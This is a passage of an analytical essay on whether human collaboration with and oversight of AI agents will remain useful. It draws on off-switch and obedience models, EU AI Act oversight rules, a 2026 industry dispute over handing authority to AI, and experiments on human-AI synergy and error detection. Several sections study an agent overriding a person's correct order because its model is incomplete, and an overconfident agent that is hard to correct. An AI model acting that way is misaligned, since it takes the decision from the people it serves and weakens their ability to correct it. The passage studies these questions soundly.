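| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

With these payoffs, asking the fallible manager is worthwhile until the agent is about 97.4% sure. Above that, the harm from the good refunds she blocks outweighs the benefit of blocking bad ones. She is like the reviewer who spoils correct work, except that the errors she might catch are about what the company wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

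The original model of the off-switch game assumes a specific pattern of human error, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls that assumption unrealistic and works out the agent's best choice for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the agent holds.

If a manager approves everything, asking her is worth the same as acting without her, because her answer doesn't depend on whether the refunds are a good idea.

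The calculation also assumes that the agent's confidence is justified. Suppose it is 99% sure that the company wants the refunds, but is right in only 70% of such cases. It would estimate that asking the fallible manager loses about 0.3. In fact, asking would be worth 6.35 and acting alone only 1. An agent that executes perfectly can still be overconfident in this way, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Making an agent doubt everything doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that underrates its own knowledge achieves less. In their simulations, this loss was steeper when the agent had more actions to choose from.

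The manager may also know facts that the agent doesn't. She may have heard this morning, for example, that the auditors arrive on Monday. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even an agent that knew her preferences exactly could make a disastrous choice because it lacked one key fact.

### Orders and the wishes behind them

In the off-switch game the person can only allow or forbid. Three of the same researchers then studied an agent that receives orders and may disobey them. In the model of Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, the person knows what she wants but sometimes orders something else by mistake. The agent treats each order as evidence. It estimates how much she cares about each feature of an outcome, such as its cost or its convenience for customers, and picks the action that scores best. The average extra value over plain obedience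 is the autonomy advantage:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R(\text{agent's action}) - R(\text{her order})]$$

where R is the value to her. An agent that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model, making the best use of her orders, never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if she makes mistakes. As evidence accumulates, the agent ends up following only the orders that were right anyway. The worse her judgement, the more the agent eventually gains by disobeying, although it learns more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

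These theorems support the view that collaboration is temporary, but they depend on the agent having the correct model. Suppose the billing agent's model includes cost and customer satisfaction but not closed accounts. The manager orders a credit on the next invoice because a refund would disturb accounts that are already closed. A refund scores better on everything in the agent's model, so the agent treats her order as a mistake and overrides it.

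In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues found that agents whose models lacked features people care about obeyed too little and could do worse than agents that always obeyed. Agents whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually reached the full advantage over always obeying. A designer who isn't sure what people care about should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

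Milli and colleagues also propose a way for an agent to detect that its model is missing something. The agent obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether each order, taken by itself, makes sense under its model. If many do not, the model is probably incomplete and the agent should go on obeying. This check improved the results of agents with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others in the long run. But it can only reveal an omission that affects orders during the trial, so the agent could easily miss a consideration that matters once a year, such as the closing of the annual accounts. Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should one day decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

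The best reply to this argument is that agents can learn preferences from old invoices, emails and complaints, without asking anyone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. An agent that used such records would still get its information from people, but nobody would have to take part in the job.

This reply works for settled preferences. The theorems of Milli and colleagues assume that a person's preferences never change and that she already knows them. But a manager who has never thought about annual contracts in a foreign currency may have no preference for an agent to discover, and may form one only after seeing what each option does to real customers. Such questions could come up several times a day for a team inventing a new product, but might not come up for months in a mature billing department.

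### More decisions upstream

Wang and colleagues argue that as agents take on more complex tasks, people will have more decisions to make, many of which depend on personal taste, an organisation's needs or information that only one individual has. They compare the change with earlier ones in programming, when people moved from assembly language, which closely follows the processor's instructions, to C and later to Python. The next step may be ordinary English or some new notation, but people will still have to tell the machine what they want.

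The comparison also supports the opposing view. Programmers who moved to C mostly stopped reading the assembly code their compilers produced. If the same happens with agents, people will stop reading code too, as Monperrus predicts, and will work only on the specification. But English is much less exact than C, so an agent working from an English description has to decide many points the description leaves open.

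Wang and colleagues studied agents' solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Two small AI models compared each solution that passed every test with the project's own fix. In 57% of cases, both models found at least one difference in how the software would behave, and such differences were more common among newer agents. Many concerned unusual inputs, but many others concerned ordinary use. The AI judges may have misread some of the code. Also, a problem description often allows more than one behaviour, so a difference isn't necessarily an error, and perfect execution wouldn't remove these differences.

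Wang and colleagues propose four dimensions for judging how well an agent works with people:

- Task alignment is how closely the agent's understanding of a task matches what the user meant.
- Steerability is how accurately the agent changes course when the user steps in at a decision point, such as the choice between a refund and a credit.
- Verification is how often a person's judgement of the finished work agrees with the truth.
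- Adaptability is how much the agent improves over repeated sessions, for example by remembering next week how a developer likes to record errors.

An agent that executed every instruction perfectly could still do badly on all four. It might misunderstand the request, ignore a change of mind, deliver work that nobody could judge, and do the same the next day. But progress on adaptability reduces the need for people, since an agent that remembers every correction needs fewer corrections. Wang and colleagues see this danger in their own proposal, because better measures of collaboration might serve mainly to collect human signals for training autonomous agents, and so speed up the replacement of the people who provided them.

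They also answer the objection that collaboration is a "fleeting need" by pointing to the many new tools that help developers review, edit and debug code. These tools are weak evidence about the future, because developers adopted them for today's fallible agents.

They write that "we don't know" whether full autonomy is the end state, but they think people will still be necessary for accountability, for judgement in new situations, and for settling what people meant. A good enough agent might have better judgement in new situations than the manager, but the other two reasons don't depend on how able the agent is.

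### An agent that asks for help

People can supply preferences without directing the work. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which the agent runs the job and calls on a person much as it would call on a search engine. The agent divides the task into steps and asks for help when a step needs human abilities (such as creativity), information (such as preferences or private knowledge) or authority (permission or acceptance of responsibility).

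Thirty-two people took part, half of them planning trips and half outlining stories. Each worked for 15 minutes with this agent and 15 minutes with a conventional assistant that left the user in charge. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy when the agent led and 72.7% when the user led. Independent readers judged the stories, and agent-led stories won 61% of their comparisons, against 37% for user-led stories. Writers also reported less mental effort when the agent led. The agent asked mostly about preferences and choices, and seldom for routine confirmation. However, some participants felt "carried along".

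Tang and colleagues did not test the agent alone, so their results do not show how much the human answers contributed. The agent's step-by-step guidance may account for much of the gain. Scripts scored the travel plans on requirements such as the budget and valid flight numbers, and meeting those requirements is a poor guide to whether the traveller would have enjoyed the trip. Experiments that vary how much people take part can test the human contribution more directly.

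Someone who expects collaboration to end can also object that answering an occasional question is hardly collaboration, just as giving a taxi driver the address isn't helping to drive. The objection is right about the amount of work. If an agent makes a change that once took a programmer all day, and only has to ask the manager one question, the programmer is no longer involved. The manager's part is harder to dismiss, because a five-minute answer may determine what every customer pays.

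Another weakness of the arrangement is that the agent chooses when to ask. It will ask at the right moments only if it recognises its own uncertainty. If it is overconfident, it may choose between refund and credit itself, and the manager may never learn that there was a choice.

### Permission and responsibility

In an office, an accountant may know that the director will approve a payment and still have no right to make it until he does. His approval gives her permission, even if she knew it was coming. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the manager's approval matters only for the information it provides, so an agent that could predict her answer with certainty would gain nothing by asking. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, an agent can be completely self-sufficient without being self-directed.

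A person or an organisation must answer for what an agent does, but nobody has to work beside it. A company can approve all of an agent's refunds under $500 in advance and accept liability for them. Customers would then know whom to sue, even though no employee took part in any particular refund. Requiring an employee to sign off on each action can even make matters worse. Someone who must sign 300 changes a day has no real chance to alter any of them, yet she may be blamed when one goes wrong.

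Even so, somebody has to set the $500 limit and be able to lower it, because an agent can act within its permissions without help but can't grant them to itself.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override a system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. Oversight measures should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with exceptions for some police and border work.

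Outside that special case, Article 14 mainly requires that people be able to step in. It doesn't require a person to approve every result, so a company could probably end routine review of a high-risk system and still comply, provided that somebody could follow what the system was doing and stop it. The stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If agents hardly ever endangered anybody's health or safety, those two reasons for oversight would weaken. The need to protect rights would weaken less, since some people would object to a machine deciding a person's case even if it always decided correctly.

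Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed it, as the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

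Laws can change, and legislators postponed this duty less than a week before it was due to begin, though they did not abolish it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and complains that the EU only gained time.

Anyone who treats a legal duty as a permanent reason to keep people in a particular task has no good answer to this reply. But someone with authority has to decide to change the law. If legislators stop requiring people to do a task, people can still decide whether that was wise, unless they eventually hand over the power to make the rules too.

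### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters of this view argue that once statistics show driverless cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. They apply the same reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention, where they think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps immoral, for people to keep control once AI does the job better.

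Mills noted that in February Amodei had spoken of wanting to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies disagreed, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

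Amodei responded on the day of the Axios report. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. Amodei also said that the reporting had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

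He said more autonomy in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases", as quoted in a second Axios article by Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. He would still slow or stop some uses to limit job disruption or to keep AI from developing more powerful AI with too little supervision. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

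Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. All these companies, including his, sell increasingly autonomous systems, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of how much control people will keep, though they do clarify the positions. Amodei expects the centaur phase in software to be brief and accepts that AI may come to write software without human help, but he rejects the strongest version of the claim, that people would no longer set the aims.

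His distinction between governing and completing a task is hard to apply in practice. Refunding one customer is a task, while setting the refund policy for all customers is governing on a small scale. But an agent that decides a million refunds by its own idea of fairness has in effect set the policy, even if each refund looks like a routine task.

The driverless-car argument is persuasive because almost everyone agrees that fewer injuries are better. People disagree much more about whether a scarce donor organ should go to the youngest patient, the sickest or the one who has waited longest. An agent could apply any of these rules flawlessly, but nobody could tell from its record whether the rule was right until people had decided what counts as success.

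## Experiments comparing people, AI, and the two together

Once people have decided what counts as success, researchers can measure whether a person still adds anything to an AI system's work. The most useful experiments compare people working alone, an AI system working alone, and people working with the AI on the same task. Most experiments don't test the AI alone, and those that do mostly use questions with a known answer.

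### Why the AI has to work alone too

Suppose the billing company gives the same 100 changes to its programmers, to an agent, and to programmers working with the agent. The programmers get 70 right, the agent 90, and the pairs 85. The pairs show augmentation, because they do better than the programmers alone, but no synergy, because they do worse than the agent alone. The company would get five more changes right by using the agent alone than by using the pairs, but a manager who tested only the programmers and the pairs would keep the pairs.

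Whether people still improve an agent's work depends on the gap between 85 and 90, which a trial can measure only if the agent also works alone. Companies have the same problem because, as Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, an organisation sees only the results of the arrangement it uses. To find out how the agent or the programmer would have done alone, it has to make them redo the same tasks, which takes computing power or an expert's time. Khosravi and Huo suggest redoing a random sample of tasks, with more repeats for whichever comparison is harder to settle, and keeping the human-agent pairs only if they do better than both the agent alone and the programmer alone.

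Experiments measure different things, such as the accuracy of diagnoses or the quality of essays. To pool them, researchers put each result on a common scale, usually Hedges' g:

$$g = J \times \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{pair}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between the two average scores, s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects an upward bias in small samples. For augmentation the baseline is the person alone, and for synergy it is the better of the two working alone. If programmers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the pairs score about 5 points more than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

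The effect size g measures differences in standard deviations but doesn't show how much they matter, so a slightly livelier essay and a missed tumour could both count as half a standard deviation. The synergy baseline is also a little too high when the person and AI are about equally good, because chance will make one of them look better and the pair is then compared with that inflated score.

### The 2024 review

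Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Most of the AI systems were older, non-generative ones that classify or predict. On average, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.64), but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

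That average combines two opposite results. The pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One group of researchers got both outcomes with the same interface and the same pool of participants. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

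Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That judgement mattered a lot because in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. If Vaccaro and colleagues are right, a person and an AI together stop outperforming the better of the two at roughly the point where the AI becomes better than the person, much as Amodei expects in software.

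The kind of task also mattered. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which participants chose among fixed options, and on these the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the estimate was +0.19, but it was based on only 34 effect sizes, and the true effect could easily be zero. Only three of the experiments divided the job between people and AI in advance. In most of the others, the person and the AI each gave a complete answer and the person made the final choice, even when the person was the weaker of the two.

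### The self-updating review

In October 2026 the same three researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which describes a review that AI agents carry out and keep up to date. The agents search for papers, read them, extract the numbers and redo the statistics as new work appears. The review covers only peer-reviewed experiments on generative AI published in English. By 26 October the agents had narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes.

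People again did better with AI than without it, with a g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 70% of people without it. However, only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, include a measurement of the AI alone. On those, the pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a g of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). The other nine-tenths of the evidence shows that AI helps people, which hardly anyone in this dispute denies, but cannot show whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

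Eight of the 54 experiments had results far from what the rest would predict. Without them, the estimate shrinks to −0.20, still clearly below zero. The synergy results also varied widely, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular billing department.

The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't establish that people become more of a burden as AI improves. The difference of 0.12 is about as large as its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The two reviews share almost no studies, and they cover different kinds of AI, tasks and participants. Without the eight unusual experiments, the newer figure is slightly closer to zero than the older one. The same loss in percentage points would also produce a more negative g in experiments where scores vary less. To find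 a trend, researchers would have to repeat the same tasks with successive models.

The pairs did better on both augmentation and synergy when people and AI handled different parts of the task. At the billing company, the manager would settle the refund policy and the agent would write the code, instead of each proposing a complete solution. The finding fits what the 2024 review suggested about decision tasks, but the evidence is weak. The synergy difference had a p-value of 0.031, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 3% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the labour may also differ from the rest in other ways.

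Working with an AI raised people's scores more when the AI was better at the task than they were and when it explained its answers. These gains don't show that people contributed much, because someone who accepts everything a strong AI proposes will score much higher than she would alone, and a persuasive explanation may just make her accept more.

The method has its own limits. Peer review takes time, so few of these experiments can have used the strongest agents of late 2026. Smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI assistance, which may mean that small experiments with disappointing results were never published. The agents doing the review can also make mistakes. When a model from another company rechecked samples of 30 papers, its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no errors in averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.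 The researchers' own checks, which they call a "sanity check", were equally small.

### When overriding the AI helps

Simple arithmetic explains why a person so often makes a stronger AI worse. If she chooses between her own answer and the AI's, the pair's result differs from the AI's only where she overrides it. So

$$\text{accuracy of the pair} - \text{accuracy of the AI} = R - W$$

where R is the share of cases in which she rightly overrides the AI and W the share in which she does so wrongly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if the AI is the more accurate of the two, the pair has synergy exactly when R is larger than W. The proof assumes that the person never rejects an answer on which she and the AI agree.

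The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose a person catches 60% of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 70% of the time, she can wrongly overrule about a quarter of its correct answers without doing net harm. If it is right 99% of the time, she can overrule only 0.6% of them. This is the earlier calculation about reviewers who spoil correct work, assuming that review is free and all mistakes are equally serious.

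Campagner and his co-authors tested their conditions on seven clinical studies. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and made a final decision. The last column shows the number of cases in which a clinician kept their own answer when the AI disagreed.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Clinician overrode AI: rightly / wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
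| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |

The pairs did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone in the last three studies, where the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the four studies where the AI was more accurate, the clinicians were wrong to override it more often than they were right to, and the pairs did worse than the AI alone. In five of the seven studies, the researchers simulated the AI's answers, so they partly chose how accurate the AI was.

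By Campagner and colleagues' own counts, clinicians in the four failures lost accuracy mainly by trusting themselves too much. When they had been wrong and the AI right, they still kept their own answer 59% to 84% of the time. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but clinicians who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have made them more stubborn. Clinicians who always deferred to the AI would have matched its accuracy, but then there would have been no reason to consult them.

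Khosravi and Huo got similar results when they reanalysed 8,723 readings in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas. In all six settings, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone. For melanoma, AI assistance closed about four-fifths of the gap between clinicians and the AI, but only about two-thirds when the AI also gave explanations.

Giving people an AI system that outperforms them does not always improve their performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 76% with it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

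### Sending each question to the person or the AI

If people are bad at deciding when to override an AI, a rule might decide for them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and more than 420 crowdworkers, who were non-experts recruited online. The questions came from existing tests of factual knowledge, science, reading long texts and spotting deception. On 952 of these questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time.

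The researchers' rules sent a question to people when the AI's stated confidence was low and, in some versions, only if the people were confident. The best rules reached 69.3% accuracy, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. A study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting so small a gain, so the result is weak evidence of any gain.

People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the actual rules couldn't identify those questions because the AI's confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong. On the deception tests, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

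Xu and colleagues also tried to improve people's accuracy on 122 questions for which the AI's confidence was lowest. They showed people the AI's two most likely answers to each question, with a short explanation for each answer. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement behind this apparent synergy came from people adopting the AI's correct answers. Showing people the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. People also tended to settle on the first of the two suggestions, even when the second was correct. Rules that chose between the AI's answer and a person's outperformed both on these hard questions when the researchers analysed individual answers, but the advantage was not statistically significant when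 they used majority votes.

In a third arrangement, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and passed the fifth it was least sure of to people. This helped with long texts and with looking up facts, but it lowered accuracy by more than 40 points on graduate-level science questions and did not help with detecting deception. In the deception tests, the AI had to help people decide whether another AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. It split the conversation by subject, for instance into questions about gardening advice, and never asked whether anyone was being deceptive. Dividing the labour went with better results in *AutoAnalysis*, but the work has to be divided sensibly.

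These figures come from a small model and untrained people. A stronger model would probably make fewer of the mistakes that crowdworkers can correct, while experts would probably correct more of the model's mistakes, especially in science. People did about as well as the AI on one of the deception tests, where people seemed to detect social manipulation and the AI seemed to detect technical threats.

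### Experiments with agents

Most of these experiments involve one question and one answer. An agent's task has many steps, so a person can contribute in more ways, and an early misunderstanding can do more damage. Experiments on such tasks are expensive to run with real people, and two of the largest from 2026 used an AI model in place of the person.

Khosravi and Huo cite one case of synergy with real programmers, on CentaurEval, a coding benchmark designed for collaboration. The agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. People were the stronger partner, as in most of the cases of synergy above. Because the agent alone failed more than 99% of the tasks, the result also provides little evidence about agents reliable enough to work unchecked.

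*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 397 tasks, such as rebooking a flight, writing code and drafting a research proposal. An agent did each task alone and then with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, playing a partner who could answer questions, comment on drafts and approve actions. When GPT-4.1 was also the agent, having a partner raised the number of research tasks it succeeded at from 4 of 30 (13.3%) to 20 (66.7%).

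Other models gained much less from the same partner. On the research tasks, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 0% and DeepSeek-V3 at 20%. Claude rarely consulted its partner on these tasks and usually submitted its own proposal, although its success rate on coding tasks doubled from 26% to 52%. The average gain across all five models and all six types of task was 8.4 points. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so in the most impressive case it was agent, partner and judge, which may have inflated the score.

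The researchers also guaranteed that the partner would have something to offer by giving it information that they hid from the agent. In one task, an airline customer asks for the cheapest flight the next day. The agent working alone keeps her in business class, while the agent that asks learns that she wants economy. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents obtain missing requirements, which is a real need, but it can't show how often ordinary work has such gaps.

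The timing of the partner's help also mattered. When a requirement was left unstated, letting the partner answer questions before the agent committed itself led to success on 29% of the tasks that GPT-4.1 had failed alone, compared with 17% when the partner commented afterwards. In coding and research, having the partner volunteer information at a fixed point led the pair to solve 27 more tasks but fail 13 that it had previously got right. Wu and colleagues attribute those failures to interventions that were too early, redundant or distracting.

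*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) reports on 1,482 sessions in which DeepSeek V3.2 played both the agent and its simulated human colleagues. The teams answered questions about archaeological data. For example, they had to identify the century in which house sizes and the number of daggers fell together for the second time. The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone, 0.68 or 0.69 with one colleague, depending on the colleague's role, and 0.63 with two.

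The researchers then made teams agree in advance on who had what information and who had to approve which steps. Scores rose to 0.72 or 0.73 with one colleague and 0.76 with two. The standard errors are about 0.05 to 0.07, so only the larger team's improvement, from 0.63 to 0.76, stands out. That team also exchanged 18 messages per session, three times as many as before. Because the same model played everyone, with slightly different instructions, the colleagues had little information that the agent lacked. The experiment is therefore best understood as a measure of the losses caused by coordination, which good organisation roughly offset here.

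*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with only four real people, all authors of the paper. In 480 rounds, the agent and a person each controlled a figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the target. On every turn, the agent decided whether to move its own figure or let the person move. The agent could see the whole maze, while the person saw only the nearby part.

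Three of the four models could solve nearly every maze alone. These three gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person's figure started closer to the target, and otherwise almost always took it themselves. The weakest model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, involved the person often, but no more often when doing so would help. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent that rarely consults people may be dividing the work correctly, and that one that consults them often may just be unable to do the job. This is a reason not to measure collaboration by counting an agent's questions.

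The experiment provides less evidence about what people can contribute. No agent let the person choose the direction of a first move without advice. The person's advantage was a better starting position. The agent could see the whole map and used the person much as it would have used a second figure of its own.

### What a fixed goal leaves out

On tasks with a fixed goal, the evidence mostly favours the claim. Where an AI does a task better than people, adding a person has usually made the results worse. This happened with both older classifiers and language models, and with both crowdworkers and doctors. Someone who expects the programmer's corrections to become worthless once agents overtake her can cite these experiments. A better agent is also harder to improve, because it makes fewer errors to correct and an override is more likely to replace a right answer.

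The same experiments give little evidence that more capable AI will automatically be a better partner. Generative systems can discuss a problem and explain their reasoning, which the classifiers of 2020 could not, but on average people working with them still did worse than the better of the two alone. Those who expect collaboration to end can say they predicted this. Their opponents can blame the usual arrangement, in which a person judges a complete answer that she could not have produced herself. They can also point to the better results when people and AI do different parts of the job. But they still have to show that a person and an agent who divide the work can do better than the agent alone when the agent is better at every part.

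The opponents' stronger objection is to the tasks themselves. To score an answer, researchers have to choose the problem, describe it fully and decide what a good result is before the AI "alone" begins. At the billing company, such an experiment could test whether the agent calculated the refunds correctly, but the instructions would already specify refunds rather than credits. Neither arm would measure the value of that choice, which the off-switch game was meant to capture.

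A fairer test would give two agents the manager's two sentences and let only one of them ask her questions. She would then judge both results without knowing which agent produced which. *HAS-BENCH* comes closest to this, but researchers wrote its partners' preferences, so the partners cannot change their minds when they see what they asked for. The fairer test might also partly support the claim that reliable agents will make human collaboration unnecessary, if two questions at the start were enough to close the gap.

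An AI that outperforms a person and an AI working together may be too unreliable to work unsupervised. In the fake-review experiment, the AI alone still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

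## Experiments on whether people catch agents' mistakes

In the break-even model, halving both the agent's error rate and the share of errors that people catch cuts the benefit of a review to a quarter. A better agent has a lower error rate by definition, but it is harder to know whether people also catch a smaller share of its errors. Experiments have tested this indirectly, by comparing how often people catch obvious and hidden errors, and common and rare ones.

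### Visible failures and silent errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular AI users. The interviewees checked more when a lot was at stake and less once the AI had done well for a while. One looked closely at an agent's work only when something was going wrong. Another realised how little they had been checking only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

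The researchers then had 36 people each use a coding agent to do six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained a silent error in two, and failed visibly in two. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in their code, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Code with a silent error passed the checks, but code with a visible failure did not, and a comment explained what was wrong with it.

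Participants readily spotted the visible failures, and they couldn't hand in the code until the checks passed. But they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. The rate varied so much between tasks that with other tasks it could easily have been 20% or 60%. The easiest error was in billing code, where the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. The hardest was in a program that was meant to merge overlapping classes in a timetable but also merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Only 1 person in 12 fixed that.

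The detection rate can fall even if reviewers stay equally careful, because a new version of an agent may make fewer visible errors but just as many silent ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, half of them visible, and its reviewers catch every visible error and 39% of the silent ones. They miss about 30 errors. If the next version makes the same 50 silent errors and no visible ones, its error rate halves, but reviewers still miss about 30 errors and the detection rate drops from about 70% to 39%. A real improvement would probably remove some silent errors too.

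In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory checks, but in 23 of those the extra checks were too general to help much, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the error, for instance by testing a charge together with an equal refund, but in five of these they didn't realise what the evidence meant. So the number of tests a reviewer runs is a poor guide to how many errors she catches.

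Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught the error. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time may have gone into making the repair.

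More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did, so experience with agents seems to be a poor substitute for being able to do the work oneself.

People also miss many errors in work by other people. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 203 reviewers of a scientific paper found about a third of its ten major errors. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors. A detection rate of 39% may therefore be fairly normal for careful reading, whether a person or an agent wrote the text.

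### Plausible records and wrong answers

Much of what agents do is not checked automatically. A person who asks an agent to look something up gets an answer and a record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which works in a web browser and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

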